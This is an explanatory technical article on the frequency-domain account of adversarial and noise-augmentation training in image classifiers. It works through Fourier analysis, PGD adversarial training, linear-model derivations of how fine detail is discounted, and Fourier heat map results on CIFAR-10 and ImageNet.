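# A frequency-domain account of the features that adversarial training makes robust

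## Background: image frequencies, adversarial training and corruption benchmarks

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "frog" or "truck". Many classifiers that do very well on clean photographs do much worse when the picture changes in ways that would hardly bother a person, such as sensor noise, slight blur, fog, or a tiny alteration that an attacker computed to cause a mistake. A classifier is robust to a change if it still gives the right label after the change. Several training methods make classifiers more robust, but a model that gets better at handling noise can get worse at handling fog.

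Fourier analysis, which represents a signal as a sum of waves, offers one explanation. In an image, coarse waves carry the broad layout of light and dark, while fine waves carry texture, grain and the sharpness of edges. On this explanation, adversarial training and training on random noise both make a classifier depend less on fine waves and more on coarse ones. That should make the classifier more robust to changes that mostly disturb fine waves and less robust to changes that mostly disturb coarse ones. Most of the evidence comes from two sets of labelled images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

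### Images as sums of waves

The spatial frequency of a wave pattern is the number of cycles it completes across an image. Take a grey picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and build it from a uniform grey, some broad vertical stripes and some faint, fine diagonal stripes. The pixel in row $m$ and column $n$ has the value

$$X[m,n] = 0.5 + 0.2\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi\cdot 2n}{32}\right) + 0.05\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi\cdot 12(m+n)}{32}\right).$$

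The broad stripes complete 2 cycles across the width, and the fine ones complete 12 along each side. The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform recovers this recipe from the pixels alone. For every pair of frequencies, $u$ cycles down and $v$ cycles across, it multiplies the image by a wave with those frequencies and adds up the products:

$$\mathcal{F}(X)[u,v] = \sum_{m,n} X[m,n]\, e^{-2\pi \sqrt{-1}\,(um+vn)/32}.$$

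Waves of any other frequency cancel out in the sum, leaving only the matching one. In this example the transform has 1,024 entries, and all but five are zero. The uniform grey produces an entry of 512 at (0, 0). The broad stripes produce two entries of 102.4, at (0, 2) and its mirror position (0, −2), because a real-valued wave always appears as a symmetric pair. The fine stripes produce two entries of 25.6, at (12, 12) and (−12, −12). The size of an entry is the amplitude at that frequency and its square is the power, so the broad stripes have four times the amplitude of the fine ones and sixteen times the power. In general the entries are complex numbers whose angles give the positions of the waves' crests, so the inverse transform can rebuild the picture exactly.

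A photograph has nonzero values in all the entries, not just five. Its Fourier spectrum is a chart of the sizes of those entries, usually with the lowest frequencies in the middle.

Filtering means setting some entries to zero and transforming back. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Lopes and colleagues, 2019) defines a low-pass filter of bandwidth B as one that keeps only a square of width B around the lowest frequency, and a high-pass filter as one that keeps only a square of the same width around the highest. With B = 9, the low-pass filter would turn the example into broad stripes on grey, and the high-pass filter would leave only the faint diagonal hatching.

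The amplitude of natural images falls roughly as 1/f, where f is the spatial frequency, so their power falls as 1/f². One reason is that scenes contain objects at all distances, so no single size stands out. Ruderman and Bialek, in *Statistics of Natural Images*, tested this on photographs of woods in New Jersey and found that power fell with an exponent of 1.81. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports 2.46 for ImageNet, fitted over a middle band of frequencies, and *Flicker-DDPM* (2026) gives 2.70 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. High frequencies are weak in every case, but how weak depends on the exponent. A wave with eight times the frequency of another has 1/64 of its power under the 1/f² rule, about 1/43 with Ruderman and Bialek's exponent, and about 1/274 with the CIFAR-10 exponent.

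If every pixel in a noise image receives an independent random number, each entry of the image's transform is a sum of equally many independent terms with weights of the same size, so every frequency has the same expected power. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) shows that the power of natural images follows 1/f^2.05, while the spectrum of Gaussian noise is flat. Yin and colleagues use "high" and "low" relative to natural images, so they count noise as a high-frequency corruption because it has a far larger share of its energy in high frequencies than a photograph does.

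### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), an early paper on the problem in deep networks, noted how odd it was that networks that generalized well to new pictures failed on pictures that looked the same as ordinary ones. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed these failures to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. In a linear model, many tiny input changes that all push the output the same way add up to a large change in the output.

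Researchers define "slightly" by limiting the size of the perturbation δ, the list of changes to the pixel values. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the size of the largest change, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under an ℓ∞ limit ε, an attacker may change every pixel value by up to ε, whereas an ℓ2 limit allows larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to all of them. The usual ℓ∞ limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 3% of the range from black to white. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so changing every value by the full 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. The Fourier transform preserves the ℓ2 norm, apart from a constant factor, so one can measure it in either pixels or waves, which is not true of the ℓ∞ norm.

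Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the defence into a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label, L for the loss (a number that is large when the model does badly) and S for the set of perturbations within the limit. The inner part of the problem is to find the perturbation that gives the current model the highest loss. The outer part is to adjust the model to make that loss as small as possible. Adversarial training means solving this problem, in effect by training the model on perturbed images instead of the originals. A naturally trained model is trained only on ordinary images.

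No one can solve the inner part exactly for a neural network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within the limit and repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right).$$

The gradient gives, for each pixel value, the direction of change that raises the loss. The sign function keeps only this direction, and each value moves by the step size α. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 steps of size 2 and a limit of 8, on a scale from 0 to 255. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) still uses a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, along with 4/255 on ImageNet and 20 steps of PGD.

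To test how close PGD comes to the true worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that gradient-based attacks will not find much worse perturbations, though it doesn't rule out rare ones that such attacks miss. Adversarial training made their wide CIFAR-10 network partly robust, with 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step attack, but its accuracy on clean images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after natural training.

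### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that tiny perturbations work because they alter patterns that really do help to predict the label. They define a feature as any measurement of an image that yields a number, such as how furry the thing in it looks. A feature is useful if that number correlates with the correct label across the data. A useful feature is robust if it stays useful after an attacker makes the worst change that a specified set of perturbations allows, and non-robust if the attacker can make it indicate the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards both kinds equally because its only objective is to predict the label.

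In one experiment, they took training images, picked a new class for each, perturbed the image slightly until a naturally trained model assigned it to that class, and gave it the new label. To a person, the new labels look wrong. Yet a fresh model trained on these images did well on the original, correctly labelled test images, so the small perturbations must have carried real information about the classes.

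Not every adversarial example works this way, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish examples that exploit features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit flaws specific to one trained network and mostly fail to fool copies trained from a different random initialization. On naturally trained models, they found that a sizable share of the weakest attacks were bugs, while stronger attacks mainly manipulated non-robust features.

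The definition does not involve frequency, but some features that people cannot see are high-frequency patterns. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet models on severely high-pass filtered photographs, whose remaining content is nearly invisible to people, and still got accuracy above 50%.

### Random noise and everyday corruptions

The other, simpler training method is Gaussian augmentation, which adds independent, normally distributed noise to every pixel of the training images. At each training iteration, Yin and colleagues drew a standard deviation uniformly between 0 and a ceiling σ, added noise of that strength and clipped the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. They set σ = 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and σ = 0.4 for ImageNet.

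Noise of this kind is large by adversarial standards. On CIFAR-10, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically has an ℓ2 norm of about 5.5, roughly three times the most that an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 permits. It does less damage because it points in a random direction. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, worked out the relation for a linear model, where a flat boundary separates right answers from wrong ones. If noise of standard deviation σ causes errors at a rate μ, the nearest error lies at the distance

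$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is only 0.23 away, more than twenty times closer than a typical noisy image. Neural networks are not linear, but most of the test images that Ford and colleagues examined lay near this prediction. A model that gets better with noise should therefore also become harder to attack, and the other way round.

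Cameras meet many other problems besides noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a standard test for them called ImageNet-C, with a smaller version, CIFAR-10-C. A corruption here is a change that no attacker has tailored to the model. ImageNet-C applies fifteen of them to ImageNet's validation images, in four families:

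- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes at five severities, which makes 75 versions of the test set. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these images, because the benchmark is meant to test models on changes they were not trained on. The score is an average over corruptions, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the worst perturbation within a limit. The benchmark stores its images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so even the Gaussian noise images have also been compressed, which matters for work on frequencies.

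Some corruptions are harder than others, and a plain average of error rates would let the hard ones dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich instead divide a model's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, an older network that serves as the yardstick. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate on corruption c at severity s, the mean corruption error (mCE) is

$$\mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}.$$

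Researchers usually write this score as a percentage, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and ResNet-50, a widely used later network, scores 76.7. Part of such a gain may reflect better accuracy on clean images, so Hendrycks and Dietterich also compute a relative version that first subtracts each network's clean error. By that measure, ResNets were no more robust than AlexNet. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways, so comparisons between papers need some care.

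An average over fifteen corruptions can also hide a trade-off. Noise and blur make up seven of the fifteen, so a model that improves on those and gets worse on one or two others will still have a better mCE.

### The fog and contrast puzzle

Ford and colleagues compared a naturally trained CIFAR-10 model with one trained with Gaussian noise augmentation and one trained adversarially. Both methods improved accuracy under every kind of noise and many kinds of blur, but reduced it under fog and lowered contrast. Gaussian augmentation produced a similar pattern on ImageNet-C. They could not check adversarial training there because no suitably robust ImageNet model was publicly available at the time.

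The link between noise and adversarial examples explains why the two methods have so much in common, but not why either would make a model worse at handling fog or low contrast, since neither method trains on images that look like these corruptions. Yin and colleagues looked for an explanation in the frequencies each corruption affects. Blur removes or alters fine waves, and noise has an unusually large share of its energy in them. Fog and reduced contrast mainly change coarse waves, and the hypothesis is that both methods teach a model to rely on those.

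## Why training on small pixel changes discounts fine detail

Fine detail, which images carry at high frequencies, helps to predict the label, and natural training uses it. Training on noise or adversarial perturbations makes a model ignore this detail, mostly because it is weak relative to the perturbation. A small pixel change can be about equally strong at every frequency, whereas images are strong at low frequencies and weak at high ones. A change large enough to obscure the fine detail can therefore still be far too small to disturb the coarse layout.

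### Fine detail helps to predict the label

The best evidence comes from Yin and colleagues' severe filtering experiments. Besides the high-pass models mentioned earlier, which got about half of the ImageNet photographs right, they trained and tested models on low-pass filtered photographs that looked like simple globs of colour. These models still got more than 30% right, compared with 0.1% from guessing.

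These figures measure each band alone, so they don't show how much fine waves add when coarse ones are also present. A CIFAR-10 comparison in the same work gives some idea of that. A model reached 96.26% accuracy on clean images without a filter, and 92.35% when its input passed through a low-pass filter of bandwidth 15, which keeps 225 of the 1,024 frequencies. The fine waves therefore added about four percentage points, and the rest of what they carry must overlap with what the coarse waves carry.

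Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, have no built-in reason to give up the accuracy that fine detail provides. Heravi, Aghdam and Puig (2015), in *Analyzing Stability of Convolutional Neural Networks in the Frequency Domain*, found that the filters of trained networks pass most frequencies. Wang, Wu and colleagues, in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split CIFAR-10 images into a low-frequency part, which looks almost identical to the original to a person, and a high-frequency part, which a person can barely see. They show eight test images that a network classified correctly from the original and from the high-frequency part, but incorrectly from the low-frequency part. They attribute this to people labeling images by their coarse content, while a network can use anything in the image.

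This creates a conflict between accuracy and robustness. If a model labels an image correctly only when the fine waves are present, and the attacker's limit is large enough to allow their removal, the model cannot be both right and robust on that image.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained networks on only the low or only the high frequencies of each image, then tested them on unfiltered images. Networks trained on low frequencies scored 62% to 77%, depending on the cut-off, while those trained on high frequencies scored 9% to 20%, where guessing gives 10%. The unfiltered test images contained strong coarse waves that were absent from the high-frequency training images, whereas Yin and colleagues filtered the test images as well. The low scores therefore show how badly such networks handle unfamiliar coarse waves, and are only weak evidence about how useful fine waves are for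 prediction.

### Flat perturbations, sloping images

Gaussian noise has an exactly flat spectrum, as the background section showed. In *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025) work out what this means for diffusion models, which are image generators that learn by removing noise. They define the signal-to-noise ratio at a frequency as the variance of the images at that frequency divided by the variance of the noise. Since only the image variance falls with frequency, the ratio is lower for fine waves at every noise level, and increasing noise obscures them first.

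An ℓ∞ limit applies to pixels, so one has to ask how strong a wave fits inside it. A cosine of amplitude ε never moves a pixel by more than ε. Over n pixels its squared values average ε²/2, which gives it an ℓ2 norm of

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{n/2}.$$

The norm does not depend on frequency, except that a uniform shift and a few patterns that alternate from one pixel to the next can reach ε√n. In one colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image, with the usual limit of 8/255, the norm is 0.71 whether the wave has 2 cycles or 12.

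A wave at the 8/255 limit has 16% of the amplitude of the broad stripes in the background section's example picture, but 63% of the amplitude of the fine ones. In general, if the amplitude of images falls as 1/f, the ratio of perturbation amplitude to image amplitude grows in proportion to f, and the ratio of their powers in proportion to f². These ratios describe the perturbation an attacker is allowed to make at one frequency, but the one an attacker actually makes also depends on the model.

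### Noise as a ridge penalty

The effect on a model is easiest to derive for a linear model with squared loss. Such a model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, which gives w·x. The loss is (y − w·x)², where y is the target, say +1 for trucks and −1 for frogs. Now add noise δ to the image, independent across pixels, with mean zero and variance σ², and average the loss over the noise:

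$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[(y - w\cdot(x+\delta))^2\big] = (y - w\cdot x)^2 + \sigma^2\|w\|_2^2.$$

The cross term vanishes because the noise averages to zero. This leaves the loss on the clean image plus a ridge penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights.

That sum stays the same if one writes the weights in terms of sine and cosine waves of unit length instead of pixels. Suppose also that the strengths of different waves are uncorrelated across images, which is roughly true if image statistics are the same at every position. The problem then splits into a separate one for each wave k, and the best weight is

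$$w_k = \frac{C_k}{S_k+\sigma^2} = \frac{C_k}{S_k}\cdot\frac{S_k}{S_k+\sigma^2}.$$

Here S_k is the variance of the images' component at wave k, and C_k is the covariance of that component with the target. The first factor, C_k/S_k, is the weight from natural training, and the second factor is the discount. The natural weight can be large for a weak wave, because a weak wave needs a large weight to affect the output. A large weight amplifies noise as much as signal.

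If S_k = 100σ²/k², the image and the noise are equally strong at 10 cycles. The discount factors are then 0.99 at 1 cycle, 0.80 at 5, 0.50 at 10 and 0.28 at 16, which is the highest frequency along one side of a CIFAR-10 image. With the steeper CIFAR-10 exponent of 2.70 and the same strength at 1 cycle, they would be 0.99, 0.56, 0.17 and 0.05. In the first case, doubling the standard deviation of the noise moves the frequency where the factor is 0.50 from 10 cycles to 5. The noise is equally strong at every frequency, so training discounts fine waves because images are weak at high frequencies. If images were strong at high frequencies and weak at low ones, the same training would discount the coarse waves.

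*Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) extended the argument to neural networks. Training with small noise leads to the same network as training on clean inputs with a penalty on the squared gradient of the outputs with respect to the inputs. In a linear model that gradient is w everywhere, so the penalty is again the ridge penalty. Bishop also covered cross-entropy, the loss that classifiers normally use. For a linear classifier that outputs a probability p, his penalty is proportional to p(1−p)‖w‖², which shrinks as the predictions become confident, while the penalty for squared loss does not.

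### The ℓ∞ adversary

Adversarial training replaces the average over perturbations with the worst one. Take a linear classifier with labels y = ±1 and the score w·x + b, whose sign decides the class. The worst perturbation moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction hurts, δ = −εy·sgn(w). Each pixel then takes ε|w_i| off the score for the right class, so

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\,(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b) = y\,(w\cdot x+b) - \varepsilon\|w\|_1,$$

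where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. With the logistic loss, adversarial training therefore minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\log\!\Big(1+\exp\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y\,(w\cdot x+b)\big)\Big).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues derived a loss of this form and compared it with an ordinary ℓ1 penalty, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. In the adversarial loss, the deduction is inside the loss function, so it stops mattering once the model is confident enough. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, adversarial training with ε = 0.25 gave good results, while an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck at more than 5% error on the training data.

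The deduction is also larger for weak waves under this rule. A wave with a tenth of the amplitude needs ten times the weight to contribute the same amount to the score, so its deduction is ten times as large. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found a version of this effect in linear regression. They divided the inputs into core features, which determine the target, and spurious features, which only correlate with it. Under ℓ∞ adversarial training, the model relied on the spurious features only when they had a larger scale than the core features. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits, it relied on them regardless of scale, because using more features forces the attacker to divide a shared budget among more of them.

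The ℓ∞ case, however, does not separate cleanly by frequency. The ridge penalty depends on the ℓ2 norm of the weights, which the Fourier transform preserves, but the ℓ∞ adversary's effect depends on the ℓ1 norm, which it does not. For a 32 by 32 image, suppose one set of weights has 1 on a single pixel and 0 everywhere else, and another has +1/32 or −1/32 at random on every pixel. Both have an ℓ2 norm of 1 and the same expected power at every frequency, so they have the same ridge penalty. But their ℓ1 norms are 1 and 32, so the ℓ∞ adversary can change the model's output 32 times as much with the second set. The norms differ because the crests of the waves that make up the first set meet at one pixel, while those of the second are scattered over the whole image.

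The ℓ∞ deduction therefore favours weights concentrated on a few pixels. Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, proved that ℓ∞ adversarial training produces sparse solutions, and Goodfellow and colleagues found that the weights of their digit network became much more localized. Localized weights contain a wide range of frequencies, so this works against a preference for coarse waves. If ℓ∞ training still makes image models rely on coarse waves, the cause is the spectrum of images, not the ℓ∞ norm.

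For a linear model, the deduction would separate by frequency if the attack had a cap on the amplitude of each Fourier coefficient instead of the change to each pixel. It would equal ε times the sum of the amplitudes of the weights' Fourier coefficients. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) study such attacks in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*. They also show that linear convolutional networks resist these attacks without adversarial training, because of the solution that gradient descent finds.

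Noise and an adversary push a linear model in a similar direction, but the adversary can push much harder. Noise with standard deviation σ typically moves the score by σ‖w‖₂, while an ℓ∞ adversary moves it by ε‖w‖₁. When σ and ε are equal, the adversary's effect can be up to √n times larger, which is about 55 times for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two in a control experiment on digits. A network with no special training misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Training with ±ε added to each pixel at random reduced the error only to 86.2%, whereas adversarial training reduced it to 17.9%.

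### One coarse feature and one fine feature

These derivations explain why fine waves lose weight, but not why a model that has learned to discount fine detail does worse when fog or a change in contrast disturbs the coarse waves. A classifier with just two features can show why.

Suppose the coarse feature averages +2 in one class and −2 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. The fine feature averages +0.3 and −0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two features vary independently within each class. The fine feature is smaller but more reliable, because its class averages lie three standard deviations from zero, compared with two for the coarse feature. On its own, the fine feature would predict the class correctly 99.9% of the time, and the coarse feature 97.7%.

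For normally distributed features like these, the best weight is the class mean divided by the variance. That gives 2/1 = 2 for the coarse feature and 0.3/0.01 = 30 for the fine one. The average score for the right class, also called the unnormalized margin, is 2 × 2 + 30 × 0.3 = 13.

Training with independent noise of standard deviation 0.5 on both features adds 0.25 to each variance. The coarse variance rises from 1 to 1.25, and its weight falls slightly, to 1.6. The fine variance rises from 0.01 to 0.26, and its weight falls sharply, to 1.15. The average score on clean inputs drops to 3.55.

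| | Natural training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse weight | 2 | 1.6 |
| Fine weight | 30 | 1.15 |
| Average score for the right class | 13 | 3.55 |
| Share of that score from the coarse feature | 31% | 90% |
| Coarse shift that flips the average input | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| Fine shift that flips the average input | 0.43 | 3.1 |
| Accuracy on clean inputs | 99.98% | 98.6% |
| Accuracy with noise of standard deviation 0.5 | 80.0% | 97.0% |
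| Accuracy after a coarse shift of 4 | 91.7% | 3.8% |
| Accuracy after a fine shift of 0.5 | 29.0% | 96.8% |

All the shifts in the table are towards the wrong class. A fine shift of 0.5 lowers the natural classifier's average score of 13 by 15, which flips its classification, but lowers the other classifier's average score of 3.55 by only 0.58. A coarse shift of 4 lowers the natural classifier's score by 8, which leaves its classification correct, but lowers the other classifier's score by 6.4, which flips its classification.

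Training with noise increased none of the weights and slightly reduced the coarse one, so the same coarse shift now moves the score less than before. The classifier still became brittle to coarse changes because it lost the fine evidence that used to outweigh them. Dividing the average score by the coarse weight gives the coarse shift that the average input can withstand. The coarse feature contributes 2 to this value in both classifiers, while the fine feature adds 4.5 after natural training but only 0.2 after training with noise.

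This also means that the trade-off does not need any special link between noise and fog. Training with noise removes the classifier's reliance on the fine feature, which is unreliable under noise but reliable under a coarse shift such as fog. The classifier learns nothing false about the coarse feature, but it can no longer use the fine feature as a check on it.

The result that no weight grew depends on the two features being independent within each class. In the regressions of Moayeri and colleagues, core and spurious features are correlated, and the best natural model gives the spurious ones no weight. Adversarial training gives them some, which makes the model do worse when the correlation breaks. In photographs, where coarse and fine waves carry overlapping information, a model may both lose its fine evidence and put more weight on coarse cues that it previously used little.

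### From two features to many

Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, solve a much more general version. They consider linear classifiers in the limit where the number of features and the number of training examples grow together, and they let the attacker have a different budget in each direction. The deduction from the score becomes

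$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\theta^{\top}\Sigma_\delta\,\theta},$$

up to a scaling constant, where θ stands for the weights and the matrix Σ_δ lists the budgets that training assumes. In their solution, the weight in each direction is divided by a sum of three terms: the strength of any ordinary ridge penalty, a multiple of the data's variance in that direction, and a multiple of the budget there. With equal budgets everywhere, this is the same kind of shrinkage as S/(S+σ²), but for an adversary instead of noise.

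The adversary still matters, because Tanner and colleagues could not reproduce the results of adversarial training by tuning the ridge penalty alone. They also found that adversarial training makes no difference when all features are equally strong and data is plentiful, since shrinking every weight by the same factor changes no decisions. When features differ in strength, a uniform defence mainly protects the weak ones, because the strong ones already have a bigger margin. Errors on clean data rise and fewer correctly classified inputs lie within the attacker's reach, so the total error under attack does not always fall. When the variances follow a power law, as they do in images, a steeper law leaves more of the features non-robust.

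Tanner and colleagues also distinguish directions that matter to the true labelling rule from those that don't. Defending the irrelevant directions does no harm, but increasing the defence of relevant ones eventually does more harm than good. Fine waves that help to predict the label are relevant, so giving them up reduces accuracy in the two-feature example.

*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) considers only attacks that leave the true label unchanged. Such attacks can exploit only the part of the classifier's weights at right angles to the true rule. For images, which weights they can exploit depends on what makes a label true. If the label depends only on what people can see, the attacks can exploit all the weight on invisible fine waves, however well those waves predict the label in the data. If some fine detail, such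 as the texture of fur, is part of what makes the picture a cat, weight on that detail need not count as a flaw. The paper still studies linear classifiers and normally distributed data, as does a 2026 analysis by Vilucchio and colleagues that it draws on.

### Where deep networks part from the linear picture

A linear model applies the same weights to every image, while a deep network has a different gradient at each one. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a linear model cannot be flat around its training points and still give them different outputs, whereas a deep network can at least represent such a function. A network could therefore, in principle, keep using fine detail while ignoring small changes to it, or estimate how noisy each image is and use fine detail only in the clean ones. A linear model can do neither, so if it gives up fine detail, it does so in every image. Bishop's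 result for networks does not settle whether they behave like linear models, because it holds only for small noise, and a standard deviation of up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 is not small.

Some networks do behave as the linear formula predicts. *Spectral Evolution Search* approximates the trained network inside a diffusion model as a locally linear filter that keeps the frequencies where the image is stronger than the noise and suppresses the others. This approximation predicts that changes to the initial noise will affect the finished picture less at higher frequencies, following an inverse power law, and the measurements fit it well. But this network is trained only to remove noise. A classifier has more freedom in what to discard, because it only has to keep enough of the picture to choose a label.

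The amount of training data also matters. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, 2023) shows that when a model has fewer parameters than training examples, adversarial training can be equivalent to ridge regression or to its ℓ1 counterpart, the lasso. When the model has more parameters than examples and the perturbation limit ε is below a certain threshold, adversarial training gives the smallest-norm solution that fits the training data exactly. Raising ε then has no effect until it crosses the threshold, where the paper reports an abrupt change. Deep networks usually have more parameters than examples, so their discount may not grow smoothly with ε.

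*Classification and Adversarial examples in an Overparameterized Linear Model* (Narang, Muthukumar and Sahai, 2021) describes a case in which adversarial examples are unrelated to weak signals in the data. The training inputs are evenly spaced points on a line, and the correct label is +1 everywhere. The model fits the labels with a sum of waves, many of which have frequencies far too high for points at that spacing to determine. The fitted curve passes through every training label and stays just above zero almost everywhere, so it classifies nearly every input correctly. But it dips below zero right next to the training points, so a tiny shift of the input is enough to cause a misclassification. These frequencies belong to the learned curve, not to an image, so discounting fine waves in the input would not obviously help.

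Penalties on a deep network's weights are also a poor substitute for noise on its inputs. *Frequency Regularization* (2025) finds that weight decay, a ridge penalty on all the weights, strongly suppresses the high-frequency content of a ResNet-18's weights but leaves the network sensitive to broadband noise. Filtering the training images is not a simple substitute either. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) reports that filtering neither cleanly shifts which spatial frequencies a network relies on nor makes it more robust to attack.

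The linear account's biggest omission may be the architecture, because the derivations above cover only the data and the perturbations. Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, argue that small convolution filters bias a network towards high frequencies. A filter that covers only a few pixels cannot be confined to a few frequencies, and stacking several such filters strengthens the effect.

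To test this, they hid a signal that revealed the class in the low, medium or high frequencies of CIFAR-10 images, and adjusted its strength to keep the signal-to-noise ratio similar across bands. All their linear networks scored close to 100% when the signal was in the low frequencies. When it was in the high frequencies, a deep linear network with small filters scored 98.5%. One with filters as wide as the image scored 41.0% and a fully connected one 41.2%, about what such models score with no hidden signal. The network also had to reuse the same small filters across the whole image, as ordinary convolutional networks do. One that used different small filters at each position scored only 54.7%. Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, showed much less of this bias towards high frequencies but were still vulnerable to attack.

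## What Fourier tests show about trained models

The linear account predicts that training on noise or on adversarial perturbations makes a model respond less to fine waves and leaves it less protected against coarse ones. Both predictions might fail for a deep network, so researchers have tested trained networks directly. They either add waves to the images and count the errors, or remove waves and measure the remaining accuracy.

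### The Fourier heat map

Yin and colleagues add one wave at a time and chart the resulting error rates in what they call a Fourier heat map. The procedure has five steps:

1. Pick a frequency (i, j) and build a real-valued pattern $U_{i,j}$ whose Fourier transform is zero everywhere except at that position and its mirror position. Scale the pattern so that its ℓ2 norm is 1.
2. Multiply the pattern by a number v, which sets the strength of the test.
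3. In each colour channel of each test image, add the pattern with a randomly chosen sign r, which is +1 or −1: $\tilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$.
4. Run the model on the perturbed images and record its error rate as the colour of cell (i, j).
5. Repeat this for every frequency, with the lowest in the middle of the chart.

For vertical stripes with 2 cycles across a CIFAR-10 image, the pattern of norm 1 is

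$$U_{0,2}[m,n] = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{1024}}\,\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi\cdot 2n}{32}\right),$$

which has an amplitude of only 0.044. With v = 4 the amplitude becomes 0.177. That is nearly as strong as the broad stripes in the background section's example picture (0.2) and three and a half times as strong as the fine ones (0.05). Since each channel gets its own sign, the added stripes are often coloured. A CIFAR-10 heat map has 1,024 cells but only 514 different patterns, because mirror positions share one.

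### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues made heat maps with v = 4 for three Wide ResNets, averaging the error over 1,000 test images. The naturally trained model made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training both greatly reduced errors at higher frequencies. But at the very lowest frequencies, both models did worse than the natural one, so the patch of low error in the middle of their maps was smaller. Yin and colleagues call this loss subtle but distinct. It affects far fewer cells than the gain does, but photographs have most of their energy in those cells, and fog and reduced contrast alter images most there.

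A second test used bands of noise instead of single waves. The noise for each channel of each CIFAR-10 test image was Gaussian, filtered to a band around either the lowest or the highest frequency, and rescaled to an ℓ2 norm of 8. With noise in a low-frequency band of width 3, the natural model had less than half the error rate of the other two models. With noise in the high-frequency bands, the other two did far better than the natural model.

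The band of width 3 contains only 9 of the 1,024 frequencies, namely the uniform shift and waves with at most one cycle along each side. Noise in this band brightens one part of the picture and darkens another, roughly as bad lighting does. At a norm of 8, it typically changes pixel values by a quarter of the range from black to white, and the natural model has a large advantage under it.

The ImageNet heat maps used ResNet-50 models, v = 15.7 and the whole validation set. They cover the central 63 by 63 frequencies, up to 31 cycles along each side of the image out of a possible 112. Gaussian augmentation again reduced errors at higher frequencies and increased them at low ones. A third model, trained with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, had the largest area of low error around the centre. Data augmentation therefore does not always make a model weaker at low frequencies.

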